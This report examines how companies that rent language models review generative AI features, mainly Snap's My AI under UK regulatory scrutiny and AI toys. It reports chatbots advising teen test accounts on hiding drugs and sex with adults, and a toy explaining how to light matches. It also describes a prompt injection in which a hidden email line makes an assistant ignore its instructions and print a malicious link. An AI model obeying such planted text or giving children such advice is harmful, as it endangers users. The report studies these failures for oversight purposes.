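# Safety review of generative AI features in consumer companies that do not build the models

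## How a consumer company adds a generative AI feature and reviews it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in reply to a request. Many consumer companies offer it without having built it themselves. A messaging app, an airline or a toymaker can add a chatbot by paying a company such as OpenAI or Google to use its large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to continue a passage with plausible words. The model supplier builds the model and sells access to it, and the deploying company puts the model into its own product and offers it to the public. The deploying company's software sends text to the model and receives replies over a paid link called an API (application programming interface).

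Renting a model lets a company add a feature quickly, but it also splits the knowledge needed to check that feature between the company and its supplier. The supplier knows how it trained the model and which tests it ran, while the deploying company knows who its customers are, how old they are and why they use the product. A safety review consists of the checks a company makes, before and after launch, to find out what harm a feature could do and to reduce it. This report is about whether deploying companies review their features well, and who could do it if they don't.

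Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, is the best documented example, because the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined it in detail and published its findings. Snapchat's owner, Snap, released My AI in February 2023, using OpenAI's GPT technology. It was the first generative AI inside a major messaging platform in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported at the launch that Snap planned to extend the chatbot to all of its 750 million monthly users worldwide, and Snap's *2025 Annual Report* still lists My AI among the app's features.

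### Companies that rent, and companies that partly rent

In 2023, Snap was clearly a deploying company. Snap (2024) announced that it would also use Google's Gemini models in My AI, for instance to translate a photograph of a street sign, so the feature now has more than one supplier. In September 2026, Snap introduced a separate assistant for its glasses. Tom's Guide's *Snapchat launches its own AI* called this assistant "homegrown", but that description doesn't establish whose model it uses.

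Apple is harder to classify. Its devices run a small language model of Apple's own, and Apple has also built OpenAI's ChatGPT into them (Constellation Insights, *Google Gemini to power Apple Intelligence*, 2026). In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple would build the next generation of its models on Gemini and continue to run them on Apple devices and Apple's private cloud (Google, 2026). Apple is therefore a deploying company for ChatGPT, but falls between deployer and developer for the Gemini-based models, because it builds them from a supplier's model.

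Companies can usefully be sorted by whether they can change the model itself, because a company that can retrain a model has remedies that one sending text over an API does not. Microsoft trains its own models as well as building products on them, so it falls outside the group of companies that don't build the models. It is still a useful comparison because its staff have written openly about how they test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which tries to make systems fail or behave harmfully in order to find their weaknesses. Few consumer companies have a red team on that scale, so Microsoft's work gives an idea of what a well-equipped reviewer can and can't do.

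### One message through My AI

The fullest public account of how a rented chatbot works is the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), which closed the regulator's investigation of My AI. Snap's own early paperwork used the example of somebody who wants to know where to find the best Mexican food in town. On the ICO's account, the question travelled like this:

1. The user typed it into a chat window that Snap had designed. (My AI also took photographs and, later, voice notes.) Snap had rules for the incoming message too. Certain kinds of query triggered a reply with vetted information and self-help resources, and moderation software scanned any photograph. Snap controlled all of this.
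2. Snap put the question into a bundle with other text: earlier queries, whether the user's stated age was between 13 and 17, the user's city if the user had allowed Snapchat to know it, and Snap's own guidelines for how My AI should answer. Snap called these guidelines "rules" or "prompts"; the usual name is a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that go to the model with each message. By November 2023 the bundle also held the personality that the user had chosen for the chatbot and short summaries of past conversations. Snap decided what went in and how to word it.
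3. OpenAI's model turned the bundle into a reply. This is the step that the supplier controlled. OpenAI had trained the model, and Snap could steer it mainly through the words it sent.
4. Snap compared the reply with a list of terms. If the reply contained one of them, the user saw an error message instead. Snap controlled the list.
5. A further Snap model looked for signs that the user might want to buy something, as a person looking for a restaurant well might. If it found them, Snap passed the query, the user's age group, an identifier and some technical data to Microsoft, which generated an advertisement to go inside the reply. Snap chose when to ask for one and Microsoft produced it, under a contract that barred Microsoft from using the identifier to profile users or to target them again later.

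Snap controlled nearly every step except the one in which the model generated the text. It could affect the text only before or after the model ran.

Snap wrote the age rule, but it protects a 14-year-old only so far as the model follows it. Snap worked out an age group for each user, using the lower of the user's declared and inferred ages, and sent it to OpenAI with an instruction to answer in a way that suited a teenager. A safeguard like the term list in step 4 is cruder, but it works the same way every time. Snap also added the age signal late. *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*, published about six weeks after launch, announced that Snap had begun to use birthdates so that the chatbot would take a user's age into account even if the user never mentioned it.

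UK data protection law divides responsibility more simply. It places the main duties on the "controller", whoever determines the purposes and means of using personal data. The ICO concluded that the American parent company, Snap Inc., was the sole controller for My AI, and treated OpenAI and Microsoft as its processors, companies that handle the data on its behalf. Snap therefore had to assess the risks to users' data, including risks that arose inside a model it had not made. Responsibility for harmful advice is a separate legal question.

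### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

To test ordinary software, a programmer chooses an input, writes down the expected output, and runs the program to see whether it produces that output. The team keeps the test and reruns it after every change. This works well because the same input gives the same output, somebody can say in advance what the right output is, and the program changes only when the team changes it.

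A rented language model fits none of these assumptions well. It normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Users can type anything. Testers seldom have a single correct reply to check against, because a question can have a very large number of acceptable replies and of bad ones, and what counts as bad depends on who is asking. The supplier may also release a new version of the model, and earlier test results then no longer describe the current product.

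Ordinary tests can still check that the age group reaches OpenAI, that the term list blocks the terms on it, and that a deleted conversation is gone. The replies themselves have to be judged by some sort of sampling.

A team that reads only a small sample of a chatbot's replies will probably miss rare bad ones. If each reply independently has probability $p$ of being bad, the chance of seeing no bad reply in a sample of $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. Snap reported that 0.01% of My AI's responses were "non-conforming", its term for text that refers to things like violence, drugs or sex, or uses hateful or bullying language. At that rate, a team that read 1,000 replies before launch would have about a 90% chance of finding no non-conforming ones. It would need to read roughly 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Every million replies to real users would include about a hundred.

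Assuming that bad replies are independent also makes the results of a random sample look more reliable than they are, because bad replies cluster. Most people asked My AI about films, sports, games, pets and maths, so the average failure rate across those conversations is a poor guide to the rate among teenagers who ask about something dangerous. Snap's definition of a non-conforming reply also doesn't cover everything a parent would object to. The most common failures Snap found were among the mildest possible, with the chatbot repeating a user's rude words, while a seriously wrong answer may not count as non-conforming if it is politely worded.

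This is a reason for red teaming, which searches for the clusters, and for staged release, in which a company launches to a small group and widens access later. Snap released My AI in stages, first to subscribers of its paid tier, Snapchat+, on 27 February 2023 and then to all UK users on 19 April. It learned a good deal in between, much of it from people who were trying to trick the chatbot. But a staged release tests the feature on whoever is in the first group. The ICO recorded that people aged 13 to 17 made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users during those first seven weeks. A company choosing a cautious first audience for an experimental chatbot would probably not have chosen one with so many teenagers.

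### The usual reviews and their blind spots

The review work tends to be divided into privacy, security, legal, content safety and responsible AI. Companies draw the boundaries between these differently, and a small company may give all five to the same two people.

Privacy reviewers examine how the feature uses personal data. In the UK and the EU, their main tool is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written assessment that the law requires before any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. It must describe what the company will do with the data, consider whether that is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to reduce them. If the risk that remains after those measures, called the residual risk, is still high, the company must consult the regulator before it begins. Snap wrote five successive DPIAs for My AI. A good DPIA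 will reveal an unexplained flow of data to an advertising partner, or a retention period that nobody has fixed. Reviewers can also use it to anticipate that people will confide in a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *My AI*, a review by an American organisation that rates media for families, points out that photographs and voice notes easily carry identifying details, and that a voice is very hard to anonymise. But a DPIA is a reasoned description of a design, so reviewers cannot learn from writing one how often the model will give a child bad advice.

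Security reviewers look for ways an outsider could get at data or take over the system. Language models give them a new problem, because instructions and the material to be processed both arrive as text, and the model often fails to tell them apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and print a malicious link. This can work even if the conventional code has no flaws. Snap's My AI had a milder form of the same weakness, since Snap's rules and the user's words went to OpenAI together. On launch day Snap admitted, in a line quoted by Fortune, that the chatbot was "prone to hallucination and can be tricked into saying just about anything". (Hallucination is the field's word for confident falsehood.) Security testers can show that a particular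 trick works, but they can't rule out all others.

The same Microsoft team found that a company learns rather little about its product by testing the model alone. Two applications built on the same model may be open to different attacks, depending on the databases, filters and tools around it, and a tester who ignores those parts will miss faults that an attacker would use. This is important for companies that rent a model, because even a supplier's good tests don't cover the product that customers use.

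Legal reviewers read contracts, advertising rules, consumer law and the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what deploying companies may build with the model. They can stop a feature that the policy forbids, or insist on a clause such as the one that kept Microsoft from profiling My AI's users. This works for promises that the company writes in advance, but lawyers can't approve the new ones a chatbot generates during a conversation before users see them.

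Content safety reviewers write the term lists and filters for the model's replies, sample conversations and decide what to block. A term list is fast and predictable and can stop obscenities, but it misses harmful replies in ordinary words, such as a friendly explanation of how to hide a drinking habit from one's parents. Filters that use AI to judge meaning handle such replies better, but they also make errors. A company that rents its model may get its filter from the same supplier. In 2023, for example, Snap planned to add OpenAI's moderation technology, so OpenAI would supply both the replies and part of the check on them.

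That leaves responsible AI review, the broadest and vaguest of the five. Reviewers ask whether the feature suits its users at all: whether it treats some groups worse than others, whether users will trust it too much, and whether a lonely teenager should have a chatbot that presents itself as a friend. The answers depend mostly on context. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model might help with creative writing or summarise patients' records, and that the second use clearly carries more risk. One of their main lessons is that harms of this kind are pervasive but difficult to measure. Standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored test questions, measure harms that somebody has already thought of. Some harms also take months to develop, so a test in the week before launch could not detect them. In its last DPIA, Snap identified one such danger, that teenagers would rely on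 My AI for emotional support and end up isolated.

### Review capacity

A company can hold all five reviews and still learn little if its reviewers lack the means to do them well. Review capacity is what a safety review needs to find real problems and affect the product. It has five parts: staff, skills, time, information, and the authority to stop a launch.

Staff means people whose job includes the review, in proportion to the number of features that need one. Total headcount is a poor guide. Snap's annual report lists 5,261 full-time employees at the end of 2025, about 54% of them in engineering roles, but those figures don't show how many people review AI features. Even a specialised team can fall behind. Microsoft had had one since 2018, but the company came to have more AI products than the team could test by hand, so the team built software to automate part of the work.

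The reviews call for very different skills, such as writing a data protection impact assessment, tricking a language model, and understanding 13-year-olds. Someone who is excellent at one may lack the others.

The time available for review runs from when a company has something to test until it has to release it, and includes time to fix the problems the tests find. Snap told the ICO that it first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. Subscribers had the feature by the end of February. That left less than two months for design, construction and review, which limited what reviewers could do but doesn't prove that the review was bad.

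A deploying company needs to know from its supplier how the model behaves, where it is known to fail, and when it is about to change. It also needs records of real conversations in its own product, which exist only after launch. Privacy review and safety review conflict over access to these records. Snap restricted employee access to My AI conversations to a few people at a time, for short periods and approved purposes, which is sound privacy practice but also means that fewer people see the replies.

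Authority is the power to delay, change or stop a feature against the wishes of the people who want to release it. A team can find faults without having this power. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to develop remedies. This arrangement is reasonable because product teams know their own code, but it doesn't establish who decides what to do if a remedy isn't ready by the launch date.

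Some of these parts can make up for a lack of others. More staff can partly make up for a short schedule, and a candid supplier can save its customers a lot of testing. But nothing can replace authority over the launch. Without it, even a large, expert team with months to work and every document it asked for can identify a harm accurately and be unable to prevent it.

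## Four views on who should check the feature

Almost everyone in this dispute agrees that somebody should check a chatbot before the public relies on it. They disagree about who can find the faults, and about whether customers should be using the product while testers look for them. Most of the public argument since late 2025 has been about AI toys, so this section draws heavily on toymakers and their critics, and some of their arguments apply only weakly to an airline's booking assistant. The views also overlap. PIRG, a network of American consumer groups, wants model suppliers to vet the developers who use their models, and its California branch supported a ban on selling the toys, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

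### Leave it to the company that sells the product

The case for trusting the deploying company starts from the limits of testing. Rare faults slip past a sample of replies, but a large enough group of customers will find them within days. A sensible company therefore tests what it can, releases the feature to a small group, watches closely and repairs quickly. The number of bad replies that customers see before a repair is roughly

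$$p \times m \times t,$$

where $p$ is the share of replies that are bad, $m$ is the number of replies per day and $t$ is the number of days until the company fixes the fault. The company can't get $p$ to zero and may not even be able to measure it, but it does control $m$ and can shorten $t$. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is bad and each user gets ten replies a day. Ten thousand users will then see about one bad reply a day between them, and ten million will see about a thousand. If the repair takes a week either way, the cautious launch costs seven bad replies and the full launch costs seven thousand.

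The deploying company also knows things about the feature that nobody else does, because it chose the audience, wrote the system prompt and built the filters. It can change any of these without asking permission. Microsoft's red team found that testing a model alone reveals little about the product built on it, which suggests that useful testing has to be done on the product itself.

Snap acted on this view when it released My AI in stages. Toymakers tend to assert it without arguing for it. Curio, which makes a talking plush toy called Gabbo, said its "guardrails are meticulously designed to protect kids" and encouraged parents to monitor conversations through its app (Veltman, 2025, *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*). Miko, a robot maker, told Veltman that facial recognition on its Miko 3 is optional, that the robot processes images on the device, and that parents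 can close a physical shutter over the camera. In The Star's *Toys are talking back thanks to AI* (2025), toymakers said AI can make play more interactive and that they take safety and privacy seriously.

These statements describe safeguards, but none includes a test result. Miko's is the most specific, and an outsider could check it, but it concerns the camera, not what the robot tells a child.

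FoloToy, a Singapore company, is a better example of repair. In November 2025 PIRG reported that FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, had talked to its testers about sex and about how to find and light matches. FoloToy first promised to remove that one toy, then suspended sales of all its products and began a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. The response was quick and fairly drastic, but it came after an outside group had published the fault, so it is stronger evidence that FoloToy was willing to fix problems than that it could find them itself.

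This view is weak where children are concerned because it relies on someone noticing a bad reply. An adult who gets a wrong refund policy from a chatbot complains, but a four-year-old who gets a strange answer from a talking bear may think nothing of it, so $t$ could be very long. The formula also gives every bad reply the same weight, even though a company can apologise for a wrong opening time or pay compensation for a wrong fare but can't undo a burn that a bad reply led to.

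### Make the company finish its assessment first

Regulators mostly accept that the deploying company should do the review, but they reject doing it after launch. When the ICO, the UK regulator, closed its My AI investigation, Stephen Almond, its executive director of regulatory risk, called the case a "warning shot for industry". In the ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), he said that organisations must rigorously assess and reduce risks to people "before bringing products to market", and that the ICO would use all its powers, including fines.

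Requiring a written assessment forces a team to make decisions before launch, while it can still change the design. A team that has to state who will use the feature, what could go wrong and how much residual risk the company accepts may find that nobody has decided. The assessment also helps hold the company accountable after a failure. The company can claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but an investigator can check the assessment to see whether somebody did, what they recommended and who overruled them.

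US senators have asked for such information after the fact. In a letter to toymakers, the Office of Senator Blackburn asked each company what internal review it conducts of the psychological, developmental and emotional risks to children before releasing an AI toy, and what testing it had done to confirm that the toy was age-appropriate. A company that already had a good assessment could send it in response.

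State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the US, want more than paperwork. According to the West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia Sends Letter to A.I. Software Companies Demanding Safeguards*, 42 of them demanded robust safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, and asked companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. They objected to companies "using our residents, especially children, as guinea pigs" for new applications. This objection applies directly to staged release, because the first people to receive a feature have seldom meaningfully agreed to an experiment.

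The attorneys general wrote mainly to companies that build models, such as OpenAI and Google, and to companion apps such as Replika. Some recipients, including Apple, also use models built by other companies, but no airline or toymaker received the letter. The reasoning probably applies to airlines and toymakers too, since a chatbot's harm to a user is no smaller when another company built the model, but the attorneys general do not make that argument in the letter.

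Companies can fairly object that whoever writes an assessment before launch doesn't yet know how often the chatbot will fail. Defenders of assessment have a good answer, which is that the document can set out a staged release, with the failure rate at which the company will stop and the evidence it needs before admitting more users. Little then separates this view from the previous one except whether an outsider can compel the company to do this. Companies can also produce a fine document for a feature they have already decided to release. Defenders have no equally good answer to that objection, since the quality of the document depends on the review capacity behind it.

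### Make the supplier ask who is building what

PIRG's case against the model suppliers begins with an oddity in how they sell. Suppliers tell the public that their chatbots are not for young children, and then sell the same models to companies that put them in teddy bears. R.J. Cross, a PIRG researcher, said in NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* that suppliers "are very hands-off about the question of safety". US senators have made the same complaint. A letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cites OpenAI's own advice that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and questions why the company then agreed to work with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. (Veltman reports that the first products from that partnership will be for families and older customers, and not for under-13s.)

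The supplier has some advantages as a checker. It knows where its model tends to fail, and it sees traffic from every toymaker that rents the model, while each toymaker sees only its own. It can reach a three-person company on another continent that has no safety reviewers and is unknown to American regulators. It can also cut off access, as OpenAI did to FoloToy within days of the Kumma report. PIRG welcomed the bear's withdrawal but called it "far from a systemic fix", as quoted by Briefly. The next toymaker could still open an account with little more than an email address and a credit card. When PIRG posed as a developer to test this, only Anthropic asked about the intended use, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

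OpenAI replies that it does police its customers. Its usage policies forbid anyone to use its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors, and a spokesperson told Veltman that the rules "apply to every developer using our API" and that the company monitors and enforces them. In Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI's representative said that companies launching products for children must themselves follow child protection and privacy law and obtain parents' consent.

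That division of labour has a sound argument behind it. The deploying company knows what it is selling and to whom, while the supplier receives only text and cannot see the toy, the age on its label or the child using it. A sign-up form would catch only the developers who answer honestly. A supplier that had to approve every use would also gain considerable power over other companies' products, including those that compete with its own.

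The argument is stronger for testing products than for vetting customers. Only the toymaker can test the finished toy, with its own filters, voice and personality. But the supplier can find out that a customer is making a toy without knowing much about the product. The system prompt for a talking bear will normally include an instruction to play a talking bear, and OpenAI already runs automated classifiers to detect uses that could harm minors. Asking developers at sign-up takes almost no effort, and a false answer gives the supplier a clear reason to close the account. So the supplier could vet its customers without also reviewing their products. The Office of Senator Padilla (2026) seems to have had a similar division in mind when it wrote to OpenAI and Mattel together, asking both about their commitments to child safety.

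### Keep it off the market until somebody shows it is safe

Other campaigners think all this checking comes too late for young children. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would ban AI toys. In Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy*, Lennon Torres of the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, points out that toy law has standards for choking hazards, lead paint and sharp edges but none for what a chatbot in a stuffed animal may say to a six-year-old. "Standards for AI in toys need to exist before it reaches kids' bedrooms," Torres says. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen compares the toys to adult strangers, saying parents would not leave a young child alone to talk with one.

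The argument shifts the burden of proof from critics to the maker. Critics of most software have to show harm before anyone withdraws it, but the maker of a physical toy has to meet a standard before selling it, partly because small children can't protect themselves. Rachel Franz of the children's group Fairplay told Veltman that it was "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here". More than 150 experts and organisations endorsed Fairplay's warning against the toys.

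Supporters of a ban on AI toys make two claims. The first is that the toys say unsuitable things, which better filters might fix. The second, which a toymaker would find much harder to answer, is that the toys take the place of people. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist quoted by Public Citizen, argues that human interaction in the first years of life is critical to healthy development, and that children should not spend with AI the time they would have spent with a caring adult. A toy that never said anything unsuitable would not meet that objection, and might make the problem worse by being better company. Public Citizen has used both arguments. Its *AI During the Holiday* advised parents to avoid the toys at least until adequate safeguards exist, while its model bill prohibits them. Common Sense Media (2026) recommends no AI toys for children five and under, and extreme caution from six to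 twelve.

California and New York have both enacted temporary bans on AI toys for children. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed a ban on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. The bill passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* (Office of Senator Padilla), and the ban runs for four years from 1 January 2027. On 24 November, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a five-year ban covering toys marketed to children of 12 and under, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026). It takes effect on 22 February 2027.

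Both bans run for a fixed term whether or not anyone shows that the toys are safe, so they do not quite match the slogan. Padilla, who wrote the California bill, presents its ban as time for lawmakers to modernise safety rules. The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) lists the rules that New York will adopt in the meantime as not yet known. Whoever writes them will have to decide how safe the toys must be. If they allow one serious failure in a million conversations, a tester would need about three million conversations without a serious failure to be 95% confident that a toy meets the standard, and the test conversations would have to resemble the way small children talk.

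The Toy Association, which represents American toymakers, opposes moratoriums and favours what it calls a study approach. Its *AI in Toys* (2026) said it was working with its members on "rigorous, voluntary AI guidelines". The association also told Veltman that responsible manufacturers already meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, including children's privacy law. Those standards don't fully answer Torres's complaint that nothing similar exists for conversation, because the association's *Statement on AI & Internet Connected Toys / Internet of Things* describes them as ensuring "the physical safety of children at play".

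The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues more convincingly in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the ban only postpones the safety questions, since lawmakers will still have to decide how to regulate the toys when it expires in 2031. It also warned that a broad definition of "toy" could include tutoring tools. It was criticising a version that covered everyone under 18, and the legislature later lowered the age to 16, which reduces the problem without removing it. Newsday reported that technology companies raised the same worry about tutoring in 2025 over a wider California bill on companion chatbots for minors, which Newsom vetoed. The postponement argument will look right if California still has no standard in 2031, though a standard by 2029 would make it look rather weak.

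### What would change their minds

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to a child is acceptable for a given benefit, but much of it depends on five questions of fact.

People who trust staged release think that many faults appear only in real use. They should concede that better review could have caught a failure if an outsider with the retail product and no inside knowledge can produce it in an afternoon, because the company could have done the same. If a company gave competent testers enough time to look for that very fault and they missed it, people who want the assessment finished first should accept that better review might not have caught it either. Hindsight makes failures look easy to find, so the best evidence of what review would have caught is a test plan written before the failure became known.

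The suppliers' position depends on whether their safeguards still hold inside another company's product. An obvious test is to send the same requests to the supplier's own chatbot and to a product that uses its model, in both short and long conversations. Similar refusal rates would support a deploying company's decision to rely on its supplier. If the product does much worse, somebody has to test each product separately, and a supplier's general assurances should give parents little confidence. Hughes reports that PIRG found toys whose limits weakened as the conversation went on, so testing only single questions would make them look safer than they are. PIRG should have less confidence in vetting at sign-up if the worst toys turn out to come from companies that would have lied on the form.

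Competition may also play a part. The attorneys general allege that the drive to be first may be putting children's health at risk, and the sponsor of New York's ban blamed a "rush to sell these toys" in Office of Senator Gounardes' *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026). Internal records would support this claim if they showed reviewers asking for more time and managers refusing because a rival was about to launch. A short schedule is weaker evidence, since a small feature may need only a short review. The claim would be less convincing if companies had held features back for safety reasons and lost little by it.

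A published commitment binds a company if the company has given something up to keep it. Sceptics of the Toy Association's voluntary guidelines should trust them more if a member delays or withdraws a profitable toy because of them, or if the association expels a member for not doing so. OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy is modest evidence in favour of usage policies, though OpenAI acted only after PIRG had made the fault public. A count of the developers that OpenAI found and stopped on its own would be better evidence. Believers in self-regulation should lose confidence in it if companies break clear promises without consequences.

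Snap carried out a more thorough review of My AI after the UK regulator investigated, which is evidence that a regulator can get one company to improve its assessment. A sceptic would also want evidence that the product changed, and that companies no regulator had contacted began to assess their features earlier. It is harder to tell whether law changed Amazon's conduct. LAist's *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amazon had unlisted most of these toys by 4 December 2026. Both governors had signed their bans by then, but neither ban was in force, and child advocacy groups had been urging Amazon to stop selling the toys until they were proven safe. It would help to know whether Amazon also removed them for customers in places with no ban coming.

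## Snap's My AI and its five risk assessments

Snap's first risk assessment of My AI was dated Friday 24 February 2023, and the company released the chatbot to paying subscribers the following Monday. Snap wrote four more assessments over the next nine months, the last after the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had threatened to halt the feature in Britain. The ICO compared all five in its published decision, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how a deploying company's risk assessments improved under pressure. Much less is public about what Snap tested, and two American states allege that it tested too little.

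### From the first idea to the regulator

Snap told the ICO that it first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023, after waiting for a version of ChatGPT good enough to work well and serve its users' interests. Staff met several times from 22 to 24 February to discuss the risks. A senior executive later stated in written evidence that they had concluded at these meetings that Snap had dealt with every high risk to both children and adults. Snap's first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is dated 24 February and its second is dated 13 April. Snap made My AI available to all UK users on 19 April.

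Teenagers, who made up about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users before the wider launch, were especially keen on it. In March, only about 25.5% of the people using Snapchat+ on an average day in the UK were aged 13 to 17. If the two figures describe roughly the same population, then

$$\frac{0.355/0.255}{0.645/0.745} \approx 1.6,$$

so a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult one to use the chatbot on a given day. Snap therefore had plenty of evidence about teenagers before the wider launch.

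On 14 March, about two weeks after the launch, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post published conversations he had with My AI from test accounts with stated ages of 15 and 13. According to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand*, My AI advised the 15-year-old's account on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent, and suggested to the 13-year-old's account candles or music to set the mood for sex with an adult. Snap replied that the technology was experimental and it had programmed My AI with guidelines to minimise harm. It announced the age signal in April and opened the chatbot to everyone in the UK five weeks after the article.

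Fowler found these faults within two weeks using the released product, so a competent tester at Snap could probably have found them before launch. Perhaps someone did, and Snap judged the risk tolerable for an experimental feature.

Snap was slow to show the ICO its assessment. It had asked for a meeting in March and put My AI on the draft agenda, but they did not meet until 20 April, the day after the full UK launch. In May the ICO asked informally for the DPIA. Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and offered instead to answer eight questions that the ICO had published for developers and users of generative AI. The ICO formally demanded the DPIA on 19 May. Snap sent the fourth DPIA on 26 May and the three earlier ones on 31 May, with parts blacked out, and supplied complete copies on 5 June.

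The blacked-out parts were links to internal documents. Snap had a sensible reason to hide them, as it said that a submission to another regulator had recently exposed it to a similar security problem. Snap said the linked documents, which it called "Quips", contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments. The ICO has not published them, and Snap may have thought harder about My AI before launch than its short DPIAs suggest.

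The ICO opened an investigation on 23 June and issued a provisional notice on 6 October. The regulator proposed to make Snap stop using UK users' data for My AI until the company produced a risk assessment that satisfied it. In practice, this meant withdrawing the chatbot from the UK. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, said the provisional findings suggested a "worrying failure" to assess the risks to children and other users. The ICO stressed that nobody should yet conclude that Snap had broken the law.

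### How Snap recorded the risk to teenagers

In each of the first four DPIAs, Snap set out its risks in tables. Staff chose one word for how likely a harm was, another for how severe it would be, and a third for the overall risk. They then listed what Snap would do about the risk and rated what remained. For users aged 13 to 17, who in Snap's view faced a "compounded" version of the risks to everybody else, all four versions had the same entries:

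| Likelihood of harm | Severity of harm | Overall risk | Snap's response | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Significant | High | Accepted | High |

The last entry recorded a high residual risk, which legally requires a company to consult the ICO before launching, and Snap had not done so. If the entry was right, Snap should not have launched My AI when it did, and a consultation would probably have delayed it.

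Snap told the ICO that "high" was a mistake. It said that staff had settled on "medium" at the February meetings, but somebody had recorded it wrongly in the first DPIA and nobody had noticed when the error was repeated in the next three. The ICO accepted this explanation, which the senior executive supported in a signed witness statement, but said that Snap's accounts of its process and of the error had been somewhat inconsistent. It also noted that an error of this importance had gone through four rounds of a process that Snap called "careful, thorough and rigorous".

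There is good reason to believe Snap. A company that knew it had accepted a high risk to children and wanted to hide it would have changed the rating before handing over the documents. Snap had the opportunity, because the ICO asked for the DPIA on 17 May and Snap dated its third and fourth versions 19 May and 26 May. But those dates also reflect badly on Snap, which issued two new versions in the nine days after the request without anyone noticing that the assessment rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high.

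The reduction to medium risk is harder to explain. The ICO provisionally criticised Snap for naming no extra measures for teenagers in the first two DPIAs, and the chatbot did not yet take account of users' birthdates at launch. General safeguards, such as the list of blocked terms, may have persuaded the people at the February meetings, but readers cannot check this because Snap recorded its ratings as single words without reasons. Snap's own staff could also easily miss the error, since they had no written explanation to compare with the rating.

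In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, privacy lawyer Ruth Boardman recommends an automatic check on any assessment that ends with a high residual risk. She also says, in companies' defence, that one-word entries and copied errors are hard to avoid when an organisation completes many of these documents. Her check would have caught Snap's error in February, but somebody would still have had to supply the missing reasons.

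### The fifth assessment compared with the first four

Snap sent the ICO its fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023, 47 days after the provisional notice. The ICO found that it went into far more depth than the earlier versions. Some of the criticisms below of those earlier versions come from the provisional notice.

| Point | First four versions, February to May 2023 | Fifth version, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
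| Path of the data | Little explanation of how Snap used OpenAI's model or chose advertisements | A step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft each do, with separate accounts for text and pictures |
| How long Snap keeps data | No clear periods for the different kinds of data | A period for each kind, such as 180 days for technical data about a query |
| Number of users | No figures; the fourth version referred readers to Snap's data science team | Daily and monthly averages for the UK, the EU and the world, and the share of teenagers |
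| Sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Snap expected to receive it but did not explore the risks | Snap treated it as unavoidable and assessed what a leak could do |
| What generative AI changes | Comparisons with search engines and older chatbots | A discussion of whether people would tell a chatbot more |
| Reasons for each rating | Single words in a table | Written reasons for seven general risks, and a separate assessment for teenagers against the 15 principles of the ICO's children's code |
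| Rejected alternatives | None | Listed, with Snap's reasons for rejecting them |
| Measures for teenagers | None in the first two versions | An age signal, a notice written for teenagers, information for parents and limits on homework help |
| Security | References to internal policies, without explanation | Limits on staff access, with logs and audits, and tools for deleting data |
| Residual risk to teenagers | High, which Snap said should have read medium | No high residual risk |

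The written reasons are the biggest improvement, because a reader can disagree with them. For example, Snap concluded that people would if anything be "more tentative" about sharing sensitive details with My AI than with older services, but acknowledged in the same DPIA that such a chatbot might lead users to share sensitive data. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with an April 2023 internal update in which Snap called the chatbot an "AI best friend". The ICO made no finding on whether Snap's conclusion was reasonable.

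Snap rated the danger that teenagers would see unsuitable content as probable and significant, and therefore high, but judged that safeguards reduced it to medium. It gave the same initial ratings to the danger that teenagers would not understand how My AI used their data, and judged that safeguards reduced this to low. It also rated the sensitive data risk as probable and significant, but called the overall risk only medium, both before and after safeguards. Snap likely meant that users would probably submit sensitive data, not that a leak was probable. This use of the scale is debatable, but readers can see what Snap did.

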